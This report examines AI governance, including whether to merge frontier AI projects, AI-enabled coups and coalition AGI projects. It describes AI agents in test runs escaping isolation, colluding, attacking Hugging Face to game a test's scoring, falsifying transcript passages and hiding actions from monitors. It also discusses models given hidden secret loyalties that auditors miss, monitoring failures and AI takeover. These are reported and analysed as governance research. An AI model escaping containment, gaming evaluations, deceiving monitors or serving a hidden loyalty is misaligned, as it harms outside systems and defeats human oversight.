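A single national project could lengthen or shorten the United States' lead over China. Pooling the West's computing power might lengthen it, which would give the United States more time to pause when AI became dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own projects or trying to slow the American one, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy might also slow the merged project. A government that had merged its laboratories to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause, however long its lead.

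A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would also attract more serious attacks, possibly sooner. Hadshar and Davidson expect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to be harder to steal. They think this would hinder weaker thieves more than China, which has the skill to steal the weights and would have a stronger motive.

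The main worry about a single national AI project is that it would concentrate power. Closing the rival projects would leave fewer people with both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. Without competitors, the project would have no commercial need to sell its best systems, so everyone outside it would have weaker AI. It would also be closely tied to the government, because it would not have to share the president's attention as five projects would.

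They tentatively conclude that centralizing is probably net bad, and they say nobody should be confident that it would be good. They also think the gap between good and bad versions of either arrangement is much larger than the gap between the two arrangements.

Commenters replied that Hadshar and Davidson underrate both the danger of AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems seize control, and the security gain from having a single project. One argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them and employ more people who might leak secrets or spy. If each of five projects had an independent 10% chance of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 41%. A single project would be less secure than the five together only if its own risk were higher than that, or about four times the risk for each of the five. Hadshar and Davidson expect the government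 to provide or require strong security for all the projects, which would reduce the risk for each but still leave five targets.

The disagreement about takeover is harder to settle. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Suppose a merger would remove a fifth of the takeover risk but add four percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. The merger would then do more good than harm only if the takeover risk were above 20%. At 10% it would remove two points of takeover risk, and at 40% it would remove eight. Someone could therefore accept everything Hadshar and Davidson say about power and still favour a merger if they think takeover is more likely. But Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a merger would reduce takeover risk significantly, because they expect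 the race with China to intensify.

In the discussion, one of the two authors defended having several projects by arguing that one careful laboratory can show the others how to build AI safely and leave them without an excuse. If each of five projects had an independent 40% chance of solving alignment, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 92%, but the chance that all five did would be only 1%. Several projects are therefore much better than one if a single success rescues the rest, but much worse if a single failure is fatal. The author thought that one success would matter more than one failure at current capabilities and for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. This is a serious concession, because a securing actor would be most useful in that later period. The same author later wrote that two projects were probably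 better than either one or six.

### Seizing power without accomplices

People who seize a state have always relied on other people for most of the work. In August 1991 the plotters against Gorbachev included the head of the KGB and the Soviet defence minister, but an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. When Wolfgang Kapp tried to take over Germany in 1920, civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike helped end his putsch within a week.

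*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove the check that comes from a leader's need for other people's cooperation. A leader could gradually replace soldiers, police and officials with AI systems. Each replacement might look like a sensible way to save money, but it would leave one fewer person able to refuse an unlawful order. Eventually one person or a very small group could take power without persuading anybody else, even in an established democracy.

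Suppose a plot needs 20 commanders to obey, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so. The chance that all 20 obey is 12%. If copies of one AI system hold the 20 posts instead, they will probably all obey or all refuse, so the chance that all 20 obey is about 90%. Human officers may follow one another's lead, which would raise the 12%. But plotters have to approach them beforehand, and any of them might report the conversation. A leader who controls how the AI systems are trained can avoid this risk.

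The simplest way to capture the project is to make its systems openly loyal to a leader. A president might commission military AI that puts the president's commands above the law, and justify this by saying that an emergency requires a short chain of command. Legislators and judges could see this happening and object while they still had some power.

Models may also favour a superior without being asked. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading models, giving each the same information about an investment. It reports that two sentences saying whether the model worked for the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor were enough to tilt its advice towards that supervisor's interests. Slanting investment advice is very different from helping with a coup, but the result suggests that an AI adviser may favour its boss even if nobody planned it.

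A secret loyalty is harder to deal with. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a model as having one if somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this. That actor, called the principal, could be the project's director, a group of officials or a foreign government. The crudest versions do one fixed thing when a trigger appears, while in the most flexible ones the model judges for itself when and how to help the principal. Davidson and his co-authors give the example of military robots that pass their security tests and carry out a coup once the army has deployed them.

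*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describe experiments suggesting that models can hide a planted loyalty or goal from auditors who can only question them. Kwon and colleagues think that regulation, market pressure and public scrutiny might deal with open loyalties, but that secret ones require technical defences.

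*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) identifies company leaders and governments as the most worrying culprits. Senior executives have direct access to the training systems and can get around security rules, and their jobs will be among the last that AI takes over. A state could instead use covert insiders to work from within until it used the AI's loyalty to take control. If AI systems train their own successors, a hidden loyalty could also pass from one generation to the next without further help from the person who planted it.

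Sole access to the best AI would help a small group seize power long before it had an army of robots. The group could use its systems to plan strategy, break into computers, design weapons and persuade the public, while its opponents had older systems or none. This would be easier in a single project, because no competitor would have a model nearly as good. If there were several projects, the others might detect or block the attempt.

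A successful plotter might not keep power for long. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone staging such a coup must trust AI systems to carry it out and cannot easily use people to control those systems. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. The risks of capture and AI takeover therefore overlap, and it would be a mistake to assume that reducing one means increasing the other.

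This argument concerns AI systems more capable than any that now exist, and nobody has a good way to estimate how often such a plot would succeed. Its strongest support is historical, since refusals by soldiers and officials have stopped real coups. Replacing those people with AI would remove that protection unless someone deliberately designed the AI to refuse too.

### Safeguards that depend on outsiders

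Davidson and his co-authors propose rules on whom AI systems obey, audits for hidden loyalties, shared access to the best systems, and divided control over the AI that governments and armies use. Fisher's *Liberty by Design* offers a good standard for judging such measures. It says that designers of a government should assume voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant, and should make sure the government would remain democratic even then. Most of the proposals come much closer to meeting this standard when several projects exist than when there is only one and nobody outside can check it.

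A military AI that refused unlawful orders would provide the check that reluctant soldiers provide now, and every copy of it would refuse together. But whoever controls its training could produce a new version that obeyed. Outsiders with access to each version could notice the change. Without them, the public would have to trust the leaders. Publishing rules for an AI also does not guarantee that it will follow them. Several AI companies say that their systems should be neutral or even-handed, yet *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) reports that some AI systems play down their own creators' controversies. Developers could train a model to resist later changes to its loyalties, but this would also make their own mistakes harder to correct.

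*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, because every secret loyalty has a person or organization behind it. Auditors can test a model for loyalty to each suspect on a short list of roughly 25 high-priority names and perhaps 500 to 2,000 insiders. They can also examine what staff ask AI systems to do, which is easier to understand than the workings of a very advanced model. Once investigators catch a culprit, the company can dismiss that person and prosecutors can bring charges, whereas catching one misaligned model does not stop the next training run from producing another.

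Several laboratories could also have their models check each other's work, since a single plotter is unlikely to have corrupted them all. If a plotter had an independent 10% chance of corrupting each of three models, the chance of corrupting all three would be 0.1%. Merging the laboratories would raise the chance back to 10% and leave no unrelated model for comparison.

Capture would weaken the project's other advantages too. There would still be few suspects, but the project's director would be one of the main ones, and the auditors might work for the director. Even if the auditors caught the director, it would achieve little if nobody could remove them from the job. Auditors who reported to a legislature could do more, as long as they could inspect the weights and training data and could not lose that access for finding something embarrassing.

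The same difficulty could arise without a merger. According to the post on secretly loyal AIs, it is more likely than not that one company will pull ahead of all the others. Hadshar and Davidson think governments could keep the risk of a decisive lead very low, for example by making the leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. A government would have to impose that rule while it could still enforce it.

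Shared access would make the merged project less of a monopoly. The project could be limited to pre-training and safety testing, with many private companies adapting its models and selling access to them. In a competitive market, a company that holds back its best systems loses customers. A merged project would share its best systems only because a policy required it, and its leaders might later reverse that policy. Model weights that other organizations already held would be much harder to take back, so sharing them early would give some protection if the project later stopped sharing. That protection would fade as the project built better models, and every extra copy would be another target for thieves.

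Separation of powers is the most promising safeguard for a single project, but only if it extends to the AI that government institutions use. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If one project supplied the army, the courts and the legislature, all three could be using models with the same hidden loyalty, and their legal independence would offer little protection.

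A legislature would be in a stronger position if it could cut off electricity to the project's data centres, which it could do without understanding the models inside. Military units with human crews would also help, as would training records held by another branch of government. These checks could work without a rival AI project, but they would have to be in place early, and they would fail if the project obtained its own power supply and guards, or persuaded the people who control the electricity not to cut it off.

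Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a centralized project from ignoring its checks and balances once it became very powerful, and say they have not seen a convincing plan. Part of the answer may be to limit the project's domestic powers, for example by giving it no role in policing or elections. Some people would also give several countries a share of control so that each could check the others. A project strong enough to stop every foreign rival might still be able to overpower the institutions supervising it. Relying less on human staff would also leave fewer people in a position to refuse to take part.

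### Whether the founders would keep control

Safeguards of this kind are useful only if the project's designers control it for long enough to install them. In *The Three Filters* (2026), Alex Amadori of the campaign group ControlAI argues that they would not keep control that long. Amadori thinks any attempt to build superintelligence first is likely to end in war between nuclear powers, extinction by misaligned AI, or a "nightmare singleton". The singleton would remain a danger even if the builders were responsible people who had solved alignment.

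The argument is that if superintelligence would let its owner easily take over every other country, any powerful actor who understood this would try to take control of the leading project. The founders' own government would probably act first, turn the work into a secret military programme, and either remove the founders or leave them in charge only in name. If that government were too slow, a foreign state would steal the technology and race ahead. If every government failed to notice, another company might take over, or a manipulative executive might rise to the top. Amadori adds that even a robust democracy would probably treat the matter as a national security emergency, which would put the military or the executive branch in charge and weaken democratic oversight.

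Each of these threats applies if the previous ones fail, so the founders' chances could be poor even if no single threat was overwhelming. If they faced four independent threats, each with a 50% chance of ending their control, they would have a 6% chance of keeping it. But the threats are not independent, because whatever kept one government from noticing would probably mislead others too. If there was a 30% chance that no outsider noticed in time, and a 50% chance that a manipulative insider took over even then, the founders would have at least a 15% chance of keeping control. Those are bad odds, but Amadori's claim that a private company has no chance at all of keeping its superintelligence is much too strong.

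One reader of *The Three Filters* objected that Amadori treats governments as command-and-control actors and leaves out the friction, uncertainty and risk aversion of real policymaking. Another noted that Soviet spies needed years to obtain atomic secrets, and suggested that a laboratory close to superintelligence could use its own AI to protect its weights. That reader also thought a laboratory might gain a decisive lead before anyone else realized what was happening. A third countered that Anthropic had announced its Mythos model loudly and in close consultation with the American government.

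Amadori accepts that a company might technically win unnoticed, but replies that it would still have to create a singleton and everyone else would have to trust it. This is convincing, because security that might protect the founders from thieves would also protect them from anyone trying to hold them to their promises.

A better reply is to accept that a government will probably take control and to decide beforehand which officials would be in charge and who could stop them. A legislature could settle this by law before an emergency, including how long any special powers would last and who would hold copies of the models. Hadshar and Davidson do not think centralization is inevitable, but they agree that if it is going to happen, it is better to push for a good version early. Amadori leaves room for this by calling what happens after a seizure "fundamentally unpredictable" and allowing that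 the result might be better than the nightmare. Amadori's argument still shows that the founders' good intentions are a poor reason to support a project, since other people may end up controlling it.

Amadori would prefer governments to agree to stop or slow progress towards superintelligence. One commenter objected that the same competitive pressures would tempt someone to start a secret project, which would be more likely to succeed as the technology spread to smaller states and private groups. Amadori replied that governments aware of the danger would treat a secret project as a declaration of war, but conceded that a ban would not solve the problem indefinitely, though it might provide a few extra decades to work out what to do.

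The same commenter noticed that Amadori's argument could also encourage a company to race faster, to finish before any government understood what it was doing. Passing a law in advance might not prevent this, because a company that disliked the terms on which it would lose control would have another reason to hurry.

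## OpenAI and Anthropic as tests of promises and control, 2023 to 2026

Nobody has built a securing actor, but two of the companies closest to having the technology for one began with promises that a securing actor might also make. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity. In 2021, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and declared safety its priority. Neither company has governed a country, and a decade is very short compared with the centuries a centralized order might have to last. Still, their records provide some evidence about whether such promises hold when they become hard to keep, and about how well an organization controls AI systems that can break into other people's computers.

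### A board that could not dismiss its chief executive

From 2019 OpenAI raised money through a for-profit company controlled by its nonprofit's board. The board had a duty to OpenAI's mission and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

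The two sides explained the dismissal differently. OpenAI's summary of a law firm's review, published in March 2024, attributed it to a loss of trust rather than worries about safety or the pace of development, and said Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Two of the departed directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, wrote in The Economist that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit. The episode is therefore poor evidence that a cautious board lost to a reckless executive, but much better evidence that a legal right to remove a leader gives little control if the people the organization depends on can all leave.

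Soldiers and officials have stopped coups by refusing orders, but at OpenAI ordinary staff defeated the board that oversaw the company by refusing to go along with it. AI workers trained to obey the board would not have resisted it, but if they had been trained to obey Altman, the board would have had no chance. The staff of a singleton could still go on strike, but they could not leave for another employer, as OpenAI's staff could have left for Microsoft.

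OpenAI's next change was slower. In December 2024 it proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit would have lost control of the company. OpenAI said it needed far more capital than it had expected and investors wanted ordinary shares. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Under the restructuring completed that October, the nonprofit owns about 26% of the company and appoints its directors. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' returns, which had been 100 times their investment for the first investors.

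OpenAI kept its official purpose through all this, but its financial terms shifted to benefit investors. Public officials whom OpenAI did not control helped to limit that shift. A world government would have no attorney general above it, so its own courts would have to limit such changes.

### Anthropic drops a pledge and then delays anyway

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with published safety plans and regular reports on risk. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

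This argument is reasonable for one company among several, but it was just as good in 2023, when Anthropic also had competitors. Since then, the pledge had come closer to requiring a sacrifice, and the binding rules for everyone that Anthropic had hoped for had not arrived. A promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing is hard, so dropping it at that point is a failure of commitment, even if the reasons were honest.

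Nine months later Anthropic did slow down. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that it had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his explanation that the company wanted better protection for its model weights and better alignment, and was not responding to an incident. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

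Sceptics doubt that this shows much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough. The post accepts that the date probably did move, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would have carried legal risk.

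The delay is also small compared with how much faster Anthropic now works. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* describes a review in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the company stopped all work for six weeks and then resumed at that speed, it would achieve in a year what would previously have taken 92 weeks. But the delay does suggest that a company can keep some of its original purpose after abandoning the formal promise.

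### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious evidence about control comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models, some of them unreleased, could exploit software flaws. The tests used tens of thousands of AI agents that were meant to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

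The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Fortune (2026) reported that they had broken into four other services. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

The agents were trying to cheat on a test. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and METR found that many of the agents involved had impossible tasks. Agents had worked out the required answers early on, but they wrongly inferred that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The attack gained them nothing because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they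 got their answers.

This was a loss of control but not subversion from within in the usual sense, since nobody had planted a secret loyalty and METR did not find a plan to take over anything. But a securing actor would also give its AI systems difficult tasks, such as finding every hidden data centre in the world, and some might be impossible. If the systems could earn credit by falsifying results, they might damage the inspection network even without seeking power.

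In the incident, copies of the same AI did not all behave alike. Some agents recognized that the attack was unethical and refused to join, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. A plotter who filled 20 posts in an institution with copies of one AI system might therefore get less uniform obedience than if all copies behaved identically.

However, communication made the differences between copies less useful. In one case an agent stopped because it had no permission to interfere with Hugging Face's systems, but it went ahead after another agent sent it an approval and a six-minute deadline. Finnveden and his co-authors want copies of an AI to discuss important questions before voting, hoping that discussion will expose errors, but here it spread one. It might be safer for each copy to record its view before hearing from the others, though this would fail if the copies found an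 unofficial way to talk.

METR also found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An order lasting for centuries would have to brief new AI systems using records written by their predecessors, so it could pass on false history from its first month.

### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack before it began. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet. The security team opened an investigation on 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, and rebuilt the affected system. The leaders of that response did not know about the earlier observations or understand what they meant, so the tests resumed and the agents found new ways around the restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasized this failure to act.

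Hugging Face caught the intrusion before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm came three days later, when agents were attacking its internal systems. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and announced its involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted. OpenAI would probably have discovered the attack eventually, because its alarm did not depend on Hugging Face.

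Before the incident, OpenAI monitored the reasoning of its models in many training runs and of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these tests. It later found that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had revised its monitoring since the attack, so the July version might not have raised the alarm in time, but no version could have done so without covering these tests. Large bureaucracies regularly make this kind of mistake, and a securing actor would probably be a very large bureaucracy.

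OpenAI then let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examine what had happened. They spent six days at its offices. OpenAI had planned on two, but invited them back twice and supplied more data. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. It allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, citing intellectual property.

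METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report disclosed. It stood by its findings but admitted that fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its editing decisions. The investigation was a much better check than none, but OpenAI controlled the investigators' access. METR has since called for independent inquiries into what causes such incidents and whether the developer's remedies would work, according to The Decoder. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

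### What OpenAI stopped and what happened next

OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model that had driven the attack. It paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored them in stages. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning, training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

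OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models needed to run. Under the new rules, staff who receive a top-priority alert should stop the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

In September a research model got past the new defences by using a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of agents attack its restrictions during the pause. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

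Three weeks later METR and Redwood disclosed weaknesses they had found in a review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

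A generous reading is that OpenAI was learning, since it contained the September incident much sooner, looked for further flaws and published what it found. But it also announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards required for each capability, just as it was deciding that a forthcoming model might have reached the highest level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the change as a response to both developments. Revising an inadequate rule is sensible, but letting the organization it restrains decide alone on the replacement is risky. A securing actor would be in that position permanently.

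### The White House accord and the new task force

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new official term for AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the one-page text commits the companies to controls during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, and outside review. Signing was voluntary, and the accord appears to have no legal force.

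Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the force adopted a charter giving it 120 days to decide how the government should deal with the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force warned companies against "delayed notification" and that one of its leaders will build a system for reporting incidents. But the meeting discussed no new laws or rules. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* noted in October that nothing released by then gave the force a role in enforcing the accord. A separate Justice Department task force, announced in November, will coordinate prosecutions and other cases involving AI. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says its main concern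 is misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters.

The companies have asked for more than this. In his November essay, Amodei urged Congress to let the government temporarily halt development of dangerous models and to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. He also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train successors. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human abilities. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. If they are right, founders who solved alignment might still be unable to supervise the AI enforcing their order.

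Critics quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) suspect both companies want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. They may be right, but a law can be useful even if its supporters have selfish motives. It would still matter a good deal whether the companies or the government chose the evaluators.

### Rivals, witnesses and the habit of stopping

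Competition explains part of the companies' bad record on promises. Anthropic gave it as the main reason for dropping its pledge, and OpenAI said it needed a new structure to raise enough money to compete. According to Business Standard, OpenAI also said its September pause hurt its competitive position, and it wants common standards so that slower, more careful companies are not at a disadvantage. A true singleton would have no competitors, so it could spend 20% more on monitoring, or stop for a year, without being overtaken.

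A securing actor that was still fighting for control would face nearly all of this competitive pressure. Amodei argues that stopping AI development altogether is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build the technology first. The leaders of a national project could make the same argument until their last rival gave up. By then they might have dropped many of the commitments that had persuaded people to trust them with a monopoly. The companies' broken promises are therefore stronger evidence about entry risk than about life under a completed singleton, where officials would have different temptations, such as protecting their jobs.

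The benefit of outsiders is harder to replace. Suppose an institution's own monitoring misses 20% of serious breaches and the victims miss 30%. If these failures are independent, only 6% go unnoticed by both. If the victims cannot speak publicly, the institution is back to missing 20%. A singleton would still have companies and citizens who could notice breaches, so it could keep this protection if it let them publish embarrassing facts about its security systems. Governments often keep such facts secret, even when they have rivals and elections.

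The pauses and disclosures count in the companies' favour. OpenAI stopped profitable work twice in three months and described its own failures in detail. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, so OpenAI had less choice about admitting the attack than about the rest, but it could have published much less and kept METR out. But the pauses lasted days or weeks, and both companies intended to go on to build more powerful AI. A securing actor might have to refuse to do that for decades, while its own researchers insisted that they now knew how to do it safely.

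Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible. Under a single world authority, a victim might have to report an intrusion to the institution that carried it out.

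## A coalition project under an interim government

If several governments jointly ran a world authority, the victim of an intrusion could at least complain to more than one of them. The most detailed plan for such an authority is in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). MacAskill and his colleagues propose that a group of democracies build AGI jointly, under an agreement they promise to replace later. Shared control is meant to keep any one leader from capturing the project, and the time limit to prevent lock-in. Forethought calls most of the series "more like work-in-progress" than its usual publications and doesn't plan to take it further.

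### How an AI project could become a government

MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, start from the point that any AGI project would have to decide who interprets the AI's written rules when they are unclear, and who may change them. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then control the AGI and every later system the project built. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the board might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. It would then be an unelected world government in practice, and would give power back only if it chose to.

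How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how much the project needs outside help. MacAskill and Hadshar say only that nobody can rule out an extreme case. They think a private company is the least likely to end up governing the world, because its own government can watch it and take it over. Other countries might restrain a single government by threatening war or withholding chip-making equipment, but they would find it harder to restrain a coalition that included the main chip-making countries. So although a coalition may be harder for one person to capture, it is more likely to become powerful enough to be worth capturing.

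### The features they favour

MacAskill and Hadshar ask which features become more desirable if the first project might turn into a world government. They don't claim these features are best overall, since government leadership, for example, might concentrate power further or lead to worse handling of misaligned AI.

They prefer several democratic governments to one, because the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. They also prefer a coalition of democracies to a global democracy, mainly because the United States would probably refuse to give up so much power and might go ahead alone. A survey across 24 countries found that 64% of respondents approved of rule by a strong leader or the military. Approval was lower in the countries most likely to join the coalition, but even there it was 31%.

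The argument about moral diversity is weaker because it relies on head count, which is a poor measure of diversity. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, and going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. But a few rich democracies might share a moral blind spot that people elsewhere would have noticed.

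Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, weighted so that small countries did not have far more influence per person than large ones. If votes followed population, a country could gain control by creating millions of digital citizens. Fixed shares prevent this but become unfair as populations change. If two countries began with equal populations and votes, and one grew tenfold, each of its citizens would have a tenth of the influence of a citizen of the other.

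Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns these ideas into a draft treaty. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban large training runs outside the project. The project would fund runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill, who wrote the plan, accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, since it would also give the project a lead long enough to allow pauses.

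Countries outside the project that gave up training frontier models would receive a share of the profits, limited access to its AI and a promise that it would not violate their sovereignty. These benefits are meant to give them less reason to steal the technology, cut corners on safety or attack the data centres. China could join, though not as a founder. If it refused and kept building its own models, the penalty would be exclusion from AI-related trade, so at first the project would be only a partial centralized exit.

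The promise about sovereignty is the hardest part to make credible, because once the project dominated the world, no outsider could enforce it. The members could write the promise into the AI's rules, but the founders would together hold 67% of the votes, just enough to change those rules by a two-thirds majority.

### Four leaders with a 20% chance each

MacAskill and Hadshar use what they call a very simplified model to argue for shared control. If there is a 20% chance that the leader of a democracy has authoritarian impulses, a project under one leader has a 20% chance of facing an attempt to make it autocratic. If n leaders share control and all must agree, the chance is 0.2^n, or 0.16% for four leaders.

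That figure holds only if the leaders' intentions are independent. Suppose a shared shock, such as a war or a worldwide panic about AI, has a 5% chance of occurring and turning all four towards autocracy. The total chance is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0016, or about 5.2%, roughly 32 times the original figure. Adding more leaders would not bring the total below 5% if the shock turned them all.

Shocks can hit several countries together, as in 1934, when Estonia, Latvia and Bulgaria all came under authoritarian rule. An AGI project would add a new kind of shared shock, because every member government might take advice from the same AI. A secret loyalty in that AI, which could help a few people capture a one-country project, could then affect all the members at once.

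Ebenezer Dukakis, a reader of the note, expects politics to link the members too. People often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home, so parties might treat each national election as a contest for control of the project. The coalition could become "a single global polity with a single point of failure." This objection is strong because control of the project would bring so much power. Dukakis would rather design global governance to survive as many simultaneous failures as possible. Another reader, damc4, adds that nobody has tested democratic institutions when elected officials could seize so much power so quickly.

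The chance of a takeover also depends on the voting rule. If three of the four leaders are enough to take control, the chance with independent leaders rises from 0.16% to 2.7%. In Forethought's plan, the United States has 52% of the votes and most decisions need only a simple majority. For those decisions, one leader is enough in the model, and the chance is 20% again.

Major decisions, such as limits on the AI's rules or the release of model weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. A plot would need the American leader and at least five of the other eight leaders. If each leader independently had a 20% chance of joining, the plot would have about a 0.2% chance of getting enough support. A well-chosen threshold can therefore protect almost as well as requiring four leaders to agree unanimously.

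However, the draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes and omits the founders' separate approval. It also lets companies buy non-voting shares. If companies bought the full 23% of shares on offer, and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could make every major decision alone. A drafter could easily fix this, but much of the protection depends on a clause or two.

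Voting rules can't constrain a member that is able to ignore the vote, and half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. MacAskill foresees an American attempt to seize the data centres after AGI arrives, and proposes giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and decrypting them would require the consent of two thirds of the founders. If a member had a 20% chance of attempting a seizure and the safeguards worked 75% of the time, the chance of a successful seizure would be 5%. But the safeguards would have to work against a government that controlled the buildings and might have the AI's help in disabling the safeguards. MacAskill isn't sure that splitting the weights is technically feasible.

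The model also covers a single moment, but leaders change. If four new leaders took office every five years, and each group had an independent 0.16% chance of being unanimously authoritarian, the chance of at least one such group would be about 0.5% over 15 years and 27% over 1,000 years. A coalition that is a reasonable guardian for a short period can therefore become a poor one if it stays in power much longer, which is a good argument for limiting its term.

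Requiring agreement can also block urgent safety measures. If each of four leaders independently had a 20% chance of objecting to one, all four would approve it only 41% of the time. This is partly why Forethought would leave daily decisions to the United States.

### Intelsat's temporary agreement

The model for the plan is Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) describes how the United States and a small group of allies founded it in 1964, two years after Congress had committed the country to a global system. The founders could move quickly because they put off their hardest disagreements. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%, and the members agreed to negotiate permanent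 terms later. For important decisions, the United States also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes, or 8.5% for some decisions after 60 days without agreement.

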